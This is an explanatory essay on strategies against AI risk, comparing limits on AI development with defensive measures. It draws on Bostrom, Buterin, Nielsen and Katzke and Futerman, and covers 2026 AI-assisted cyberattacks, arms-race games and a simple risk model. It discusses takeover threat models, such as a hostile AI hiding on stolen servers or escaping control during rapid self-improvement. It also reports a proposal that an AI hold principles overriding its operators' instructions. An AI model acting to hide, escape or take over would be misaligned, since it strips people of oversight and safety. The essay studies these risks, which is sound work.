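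Obeying the law also has benefits for people. Barten and Martin mention money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. After discovering the break-in of July 2026, Hugging Face could announce it and ask other companies for help, whereas an AI hiding on stolen servers has to avoid attention. The legal handicap is therefore likely to matter most if the attack is over within hours. A slow takeover would give police, courts and armies time to use their larger resources.

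Owners of powerful AIs might have a similar handicap. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd imagines a world where many people have AIs that obey them perfectly and can improve themselves. Anyone could order theirs to hide, build factories underground, and develop weapons until it was ready to take over. Decent people would hesitate to give such an order, so the first person to give it would probably be one of the worst. Herd notes that the nuclear powers have avoided this kind of disaster so far, but there are only nine. He thinks a handful of governments with superintelligent AIs might also manage it for a while.

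A commenter objected that if whoever attacks first wins, then a well-meaning group could also act first and stop everyone else, so a pivotal act cannot be as difficult as Herd suggests. Herd answered that the act could be possible but very bloody, which is why well-meaning people would put it off.

### The attacks of 2026

Until recently, arguments about whether AI favours attackers or defenders in computer security rested mostly on theory. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers used tools that security staff normally use to test their own defences. Some, such as Artex and Cairn, are free to download. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde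 setembro* (2026) adds that the attackers ran the tools on cheap open models or bought access to other models from illegal resellers. Some services went down, and attackers got into some organisations' systems.

The agency found nothing new in the methods. UA.News reports that the tools looked for systems connected to the internet, tried lists of weak passwords, and misused the interfaces programs use to exchange data. They did not exploit known but unpatched flaws. However, they were faster, and could find in minutes a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years. CyberScoop reported in November 2026, in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, that the agency judged good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

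That is encouraging for anyone who relies on defence, and it fits the agency's other findings. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026) reports that in the year to August 2026, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive messages and misuse of valid accounts. The agency counted 80 nationally significant attacks that year, compared with 204 the year before, a figure reported in HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* (2025). If the agency counted the same way both times, serious attacks became much rarer while AI was improving quickly. But the later count ended just as the recent rise began.

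The finding about good practice covers only the attacks that happened, and attackers choose the easiest way in. While many organisations still have weak passwords, criminals have little reason to look for anything cleverer. If every organisation fixed its passwords, some criminals would give up, but others would turn to AI models, which are increasingly good at finding unknown flaws. The agency's figure therefore shows how much protection ordinary precautions would give now, but not how much they would give after attackers adapted.

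Defenders are using AI too. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes DROMOS, a British project that uses leading models to search government software for flaws and found hundreds of possible flaws in its pilot. The NCSC is also planning a national system of automated defence over five years. It warns that the gap is widening between organisations that use AI to protect themselves and those with weak security. Average security across the country could therefore improve while some organisations, such as hospitals with old computers, become easier to attack.

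Richard Horne, who runs the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), blames the weaknesses on underspending. "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap," he said, as quoted in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. The agency expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by hostile states, which have more patience and skill than most criminals.

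The criminals and states behind these attacks differ from a hostile superintelligence in what they want as well as in skill. A gang that locks a hospital's records wants the hospital to survive and pay, and its members want to stay out of prison. Even a hostile state needs food, trade and a habitable planet afterwards. These needs limit how far human attackers will go. An AI that did not depend on people might have no such reasons to hold back, and might find methods that no human attacker has tried. Good passwords would stop nearly all of today's attacks, but this is weak evidence that defences would hold against a superintelligence.

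The record is a better guide to the defenders, because they would be the same people and organisations in either case. They have known for decades that default passwords are dangerous, yet many have not taken the few minutes needed to change them. Sensors in every building and proofs for every critical program would take much more money and work, and people might have only a few years to put them in place.

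## What each side costs, and how the two depend on each other

A limit on AI development could give defenders more than a few years, but both limits and protection have drawbacks. The two kinds of strategy differ in which good uses of AI they block, how much power they concentrate, how much they alarm rivals and how many people have to take part.

### Blocking good uses along with bad

Restrictions on an AI model usually affect scientists as well as terrorists. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of virology. A developer could make a model unlearn the subject, or block questions about it, so that it could not help anyone design a dangerous virus. But medical students could then no longer use it to study virology, and laboratories could no longer use it to help develop vaccines.

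Broader restrictions give up more of AI's benefits. Removing a model's knowledge of virology would not affect an accountant who uses it, whereas a worldwide halt would postpone all the benefits of later models. Buterin is uneasy about delay because technology has done so much for health and life expectancy. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, shares that unease but points out that people have often gained by giving up dangerous products, even very profitable ones, such as asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Industry found substitutes for both. Whether superintelligence has a substitute depends on what narrower AI, such as Aguirre's Tool AI, could deliver.

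Good protection lets people keep more of the benefits of AI, particularly those of open models. Researchers outside the company that made an open model can examine it, and small firms can build on it without asking permission. But people have also used open models to make fake sexual images of real people and images of child abuse. Bernardi and colleagues argue that if society doesn't adapt, restricting openness is the main way to prevent unacceptable harm.

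Defensive measures also get in the way of good uses. An email filter sometimes deletes a genuine message, and a rule that two people must approve every payment takes up both people's time. But the people who put up with the inconvenience usually get the protection, and can drop the measure if it isn't worth the trouble. A patient can't opt out of a halt on an AI that might have found a drug they need.

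### One controller or many

Any limit gives power to whoever enforces it. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument that people may one day have to accept a great deal of such power. It compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

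His main example is a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass. Governments could not keep the method secret for long, because other scientists would rediscover it, and they could not confiscate all the glass and metal. The few people who want to destroy a city would be able to do it.

According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". He gives that condition three features:

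- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary so much that some would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

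Having fewer would-be attackers would help surprisingly little. Nobody knows how many it would take to devastate civilisation with a technology not yet invented. If the number needed could be anything from one to 100,000, with each power of ten equally likely, halving the number of attackers would prevent disaster in about 6 per cent of cases, because it lowers their number by only 0.3 of a power of ten in a range of five. Bostrom's rough figure is 5 or 10 per cent. By the same arithmetic, spreading a dangerous AI could greatly increase the risk. If a thousand times as many people get it, the number of potential attackers rises by three powers of ten, which is more than half the range.

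Bostrom concludes that a general solution would need extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the recordings and alerts an officer when somebody seems to be preparing an attack. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

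He acknowledges that such a system could protect a dictator from rebellion, and that a world government would be a "single point of failure", since one captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He explicitly declines to judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. The essay offers one reason in favour of such a system, though people often take it as a plea for surveillance.

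Buterin gives more weight to the dangers. In passages that Nielsen quotes, he worries that the tools that let a few hundred employees serve 100 million customers could also let a five-person board rule a country. He also warns that a dictator today needs soldiers who will obey, but one with a robot army could have an invasion under way within hours of taking offence at something online.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if a democracy won the race for superintelligence, an AI strong enough to dominate other countries would also let the few people in charge of it dominate their own. Those people might be the leaders of one company or part of the security services. They think such an AI would need principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers can refuse an illegal order. Developers working quickly and in secret would have little chance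 to settle those principles with the public.

Buterin ran nine polls asking his Twitter followers whether they would prefer a single group to have a monopoly on advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or a ten-year delay for everyone. Each poll named a different group. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen notes that followers of the co-founder of a decentralised currency are not a neutral sample. Even so, the polls show that some people who dislike central control would rather limit everyone than let one group have a monopoly.

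Spreading powerful AI widely is the obvious alternative to a monopoly, but the resulting balance of power may not last. Buterin came to suspect that such balances are unstable after trying to keep power dispersed within Ethereum. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said AI could make them less stable. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, but if the growth rate itself rises, a small lead widens.

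Suppose two AIs start with abilities of 1.1 and 1, and each grows at a rate equal to the square of its current ability. After 0.9 units of time, the leader has reached 110 and the other 10, so the leader is now 11 times as capable instead of 10 per cent more capable. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the lead would still be 10 per cent.

Kokotajlo looks for a position between the two. He agrees with Buterin that a single AI hegemon is not the only way forward, but he thinks people sometimes have to go after the threat itself, as society does when it catches murderers instead of giving everybody body armour. He wants countries to govern AI development together, which he says would be a hegemon only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. A commenter, Noah Weinberger, replied that the Security Council is a discouraging model, since any of its five permanent members can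 veto a binding resolution. Tom Davidson concluded from Buterin's case for defence that, if protection can hold, the world has less need of a single project and is in much better shape if only one of several companies solves alignment.

Bostrom and Buterin disagree less about tyranny than about what technology will make possible. For Bostrom, a vulnerability closes once people can affordably prevent the damage. If that happens soon after each dangerous invention, mass surveillance is unnecessary. Nielsen writes about "recipes for ruin", meaning civilisation-threatening technologies that are trivial to make once somebody knows how. Nobody knows whether any exist. If none do, he finds Buterin's programme very sensible. If some do, he calls it a good start that doesn't address the central problem, because the only safe policy may be never to learn the recipe.

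Waiting to find out is risky because building a surveillance system takes years, and a black ball might leave only days to respond. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it switched off, but Bostrom concedes that even this raises the risk of oppression, since somebody could turn it on for the wrong reasons. He suggests designing it so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it.

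### Racing and the security dilemma

Offensive strategies can also frighten other countries. International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when one country's attempt to make itself safer makes its rivals less safe, so that they respond and everyone ends up worse off. The standard example is building more missiles, but racing to build a friendly superintelligence first may create a worse dilemma.

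Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, and try to show that these assumptions count against racing. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons.
2. Governments understand this and act rationally to survive.
3. A country that is losing the race therefore has reason to sabotage or attack the leader before it finishes.
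4. The advantage can be decisive only if the AI improves extremely fast, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress.
5. Very fast improvement is also when people are most likely to lose control.
6. Therefore racing endangers the racer, even if it wins.

If rivals can steal the research, they keep pace and the leader gains little. Good security would prevent the theft but not remove the danger, because rivals who can't steal the research have more reason to attack.

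Whether countries can avoid the race depends on what kind of game they are playing. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They assign illustrative values to the outcomes.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 each | Country 0, rival 2 |
| Country races | Country 2, rival 0 | 1 each |

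Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is greater than 1/9, so each country needs to be only a little over 11 per cent confident that the other will hold back. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give both countries enough confidence to hold back.

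The conclusion depends heavily on the values. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each country would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back. If racing alone were worth 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so trust would not help. A leader who expects superintelligence to be easy to control, and expects to be the one controlling it, may well see the game that way. The argument for restraint therefore works only if leaders worry about winning the race as well as losing it.

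Katzke and Futerman also show how a worried country might still race. Suppose the American government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, but that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it, an outcome it considers just as bad. The government will then build superintelligence, although doing so risks everyone's survival. Inspections that cut the 20 per cent risk to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

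Arms inspections often fail because a country that lets inspectors in to prove it has no forbidden weapon may also show them where it keeps the permitted ones. Treaties therefore work best for technology that inspectors can easily tell apart from civilian equipment and that a country has not yet built into its whole economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it needs enormous data centres that satellites can see, though they admit that this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or train with much less computing.

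Vaccines and software repairs alarm hardly anyone, but a rival cannot easily tell whether a country is training a powerful model to protect its own hospitals or to attack another country's. Defence that depends on having the best AI can therefore provoke a race, just as an openly offensive project can.

### How many people have to take part

A cap on training has to cover perhaps a few dozen organisations, at least at first, and governments can reach many of them through a handful of chip makers. Protection has to reach every hospital, power company and household that an attacker might target. Each has to adopt it legally and mostly voluntarily, while an attacker can act as soon as the tool works.

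Protection also has to be paid for repeatedly, to keep up with each new generation of AI. Nielsen objects that Buterin's programme leaves open how to make protection profitable when most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. He gives the example of Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit, because companies would then have more reason to prepare for the next pandemic.

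Limits need fewer participants than defenses do, but they can fail if even one needed participant stays out. A hospital that repairs its software, by contrast, is safer even if other hospitals do nothing.

### Multiplying two chances

A simple model helps to compare what the two sides contribute. Let c be the chance that a dangerous AI comes to exist, and h the chance of catastrophe if it does. The risk is then

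risk = c × h

Offensive strategies mainly lower c, and defensive strategies lower h. The figures below are invented.

| Policy | c | h | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Halve c | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Halve h | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Halve both | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Release models openly so that defenders can use them | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

Each side's work remains useful no matter how much the other achieves, because the chances multiply. As with the three factors of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, money should go to whichever chance is cheaper to halve next.

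The last row shows how a policy that helps defenders can still raise the risk. Open release lowers h by a quarter, but it also gives more people access to the models, and one of them might turn a model into something dangerous. With h at 0.3, the policy reduces the risk only if c stays below about 0.67. Supporters and critics of open models often argue about only one of these numbers.

The model treats c and h as independent, but they usually aren't. A treaty that drives development underground might lower c but raise h, because any AI that did appear would come from somebody with no interest in safety. Alignment research could lower c by making dangerous systems rarer, and also lower h if the resulting trustworthy AIs help with defence.

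The value of h also depends on the kind of AI. If h is the chance of a worldwide catastrophe, it is probably small for a model that helps criminals hack into hospitals, but it may be close to 1 for a hostile superintelligence. Suppose h is 0.95 and c is 0.5, so that the risk is 0.475. A tremendous defensive effort that lowered h to 0.9 would reduce the risk only to 0.45, while halving c would reduce it to about 0.24. This is consistent with Kokotajlo's view that it may be tolerable for some weaker AIs to be misaligned, but not for the strongest ones. Buterin would use a lower h, provided that no single actor gets far ahead, so much of their disagreement is about the value of h.

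The model also leaves out time. A ten-year moratorium postpones the danger but doesn't reduce c in the long run if everyone then resumes where they stopped. It lowers the eventual risk only if people use the ten years to improve alignment or protection. If defensive work cuts h by a tenth each year, then after five years h falls from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.9^5, or about 0.24. With c at 0.5, the risk falls from 0.20 to 0.12. Without that work, it stays at 0.20.

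### The defenders' head start

Even without a moratorium, defenders get some time, because a new capability takes a while to spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because both chips and algorithms had improved. In their terms, such improvements have an access effect, which lets more people afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which gives big spenders more performance for their money. The biggest developers therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and can stay ahead as older abilities spread.

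Bernardi and colleagues suggest that careful developers could use that lead to help repair other people's software before weaker models reach criminals. Governments could require big developers to test for dangerous abilities and report them early, because the time left to prepare starts shrinking as soon as a capability exists, even if no one has noticed it.

Pilz and colleagues see several ways for the lead to lose its value:

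- Extra performance may stop helping. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so later leaders had nothing left to gain.
- Attack may simply be easier. A superb model of proteins might fail to find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker one designed.
- A dangerous ability may first appear in a small specialised system, and not with the big developers at all. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did.

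By late 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only months behind the best closed models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the hacking and security skills that the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap in these skills at four to seven months. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of the year.

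The answer depends partly on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of eight to ten months on those with secret questions, but four to six months on public ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, which would make their models look better than they are. If so, defenders could have somewhat longer than the headline figures suggest.

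Project Glasswing shows how little defenders can get done before downloadable models catch up. Its partners received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the lag was six or seven months, downloadable models would have reached the same level by about October or November. The project's public ledger still showed few fixes at that point, so defenders seem to have lost their head start long before they finished the work.

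A longer delay would help with that backlog by giving maintainers time to check reports and hospitals time to install repairs. Neither job requires better models than those that already exist. Delay would be less helpful where defenders still lack the tools they need. Nobody has built a tool that helps people see through superhumanly persuasive arguments, and if building one takes more advanced AI, a halt would keep it from defenders as well.

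It also matters who slows down. Suppose a careful company is six months ahead and pauses for three while its competitors carry on. Its lead shrinks to three months, which leaves it less time to protect others from what the competitors will soon have. If they all pause for three months, the company keeps its six-month lead and defenders gain three months. A moratorium that only some developers observe could therefore be worse for defence than none, since it would mainly slow the developers most willing to help.

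Even Buterin, whose programme leans furthest towards defence, wants to keep a pause in reserve. Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his warning from January 2025 that "we can't just accelerate the good".

### Whether protection weakens support for limits

People who feel safe may see no need for restrictions. A government with excellent cyber defences might allow models that it would otherwise have banned, and a company could cite those defences when lobbying against a cap. This would be reasonable if the defences worked equally well against every threat, but they might stop criminals and still fail against a superintelligence.

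Nielsen thinks societies respond more strongly to dangerous technology the worse the threat looks, and cites the treaties that protected the ozone layer. Bostrom similarly expects spectacular disasters to create support for drastic measures. By that reasoning, defences that prevent small disasters also remove the warnings, and people might be unprepared for a large one.

The history of nuclear weapons is evidence that leaving people exposed to a danger does not reliably produce limits on it. For decades nobody had a reliable defence against a missile attack, and both superpowers knew it, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. Even if exposure did produce limits, deliberately leaving hospitals open to attack to push legislators to act would be indefensible.

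Protection can also make an agreement easier to sign, because a country loses less if its rival cheats. In the game that Katzke and Futerman describe, a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0. If good defences raised that to 0.5, because the country could survive being cheated for a while, holding back would be worth 10p + 0.5(1 − p), where p is the chance that the rival also holds back. That beats the 1 + p from racing whenever p is above about 6 per cent, instead of 11 per cent without the defences. But defences could make an agreement harder to sign if they helped the racing country more, by protecting it from retaliation, as critics feared Reagan's missile shield would.

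Good monitoring produces evidence that supports limits on AI. For example, Hugging Face detected the break-in that preceded the industry's calls for a slowdown. Protection seems most likely to weaken support for limits if its promoters say it works against every kind of AI.

### Which plan fits which future

People who think about AI governance sometimes call a complete plan a "theory of victory". It has to describe a world in which AI risk stays negligible for a very long time, and a plausible way to get there. It should also leave later generations free to choose something else. Three candidates are an indefinite moratorium, an "AI Leviathan" and defensive acceleration.

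A moratorium would leave the most options open, because people could lift it when they were ready, but it would need unprecedented cooperation and, eventually, control over small computers as well as large ones. An AI Leviathan, which is a single well-controlled AI or an agency equipped with one, would solve the problem of enforcement by stopping anyone from building a dangerous rival, but mistakes in building it might be permanent. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed something similar in 1945, arguing that the United States should use its brief monopoly on atomic bombs to impose disarmament on everyone else.

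Defensive acceleration requires neither a treaty nor a ruler, but it depends on people knowing in advance which technologies will protect them and on someone paying for them. It may work better alongside a moratorium than alone.

The choice between such plans depends largely on how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI (AI that could replace a human remote worker at any important task) arrives. The table gives one set of judgements about three closely related plans. Under "cooperative development", several careful developers work under regulation and use their AI for protection. Under "strategic advantage", one country or alliance races to build transformative AI first.

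| Time until transformative AI | Alignment is easy | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if only a year or two remains | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development under strict oversight, or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

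Long timelines favour cooperation because regulation, alignment research and protection all take years. If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins the race, because nobody could control the resulting AI. A moratorium also becomes attractive when timelines are very short, even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

These judgements assume that all three plans are possible and that nobody has a prior reason to prefer one. Both assumptions are questionable. Cooperative development is closest to what governments already do, and a moratorium is furthest from it. A moratorium is also the table's recommendation where there is least time to negotiate one. Katzke and Futerman would object to the top row in particular, since they think a race could start a war before anyone had the advantage. Kokotajlo's forecast for 2028 falls in that row.

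Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, it matters how easily a country can change strategy. It can move from cooperative development to a moratorium by tightening the rules step by step, or to a race by abandoning them. A race is much harder to leave, because by then rivals are racing too and trust each other less. Leaving a moratorium is possible but hazardous if chips have kept improving. This favours starting with cooperation, as long as governments build the means of inspection early enough to switch.
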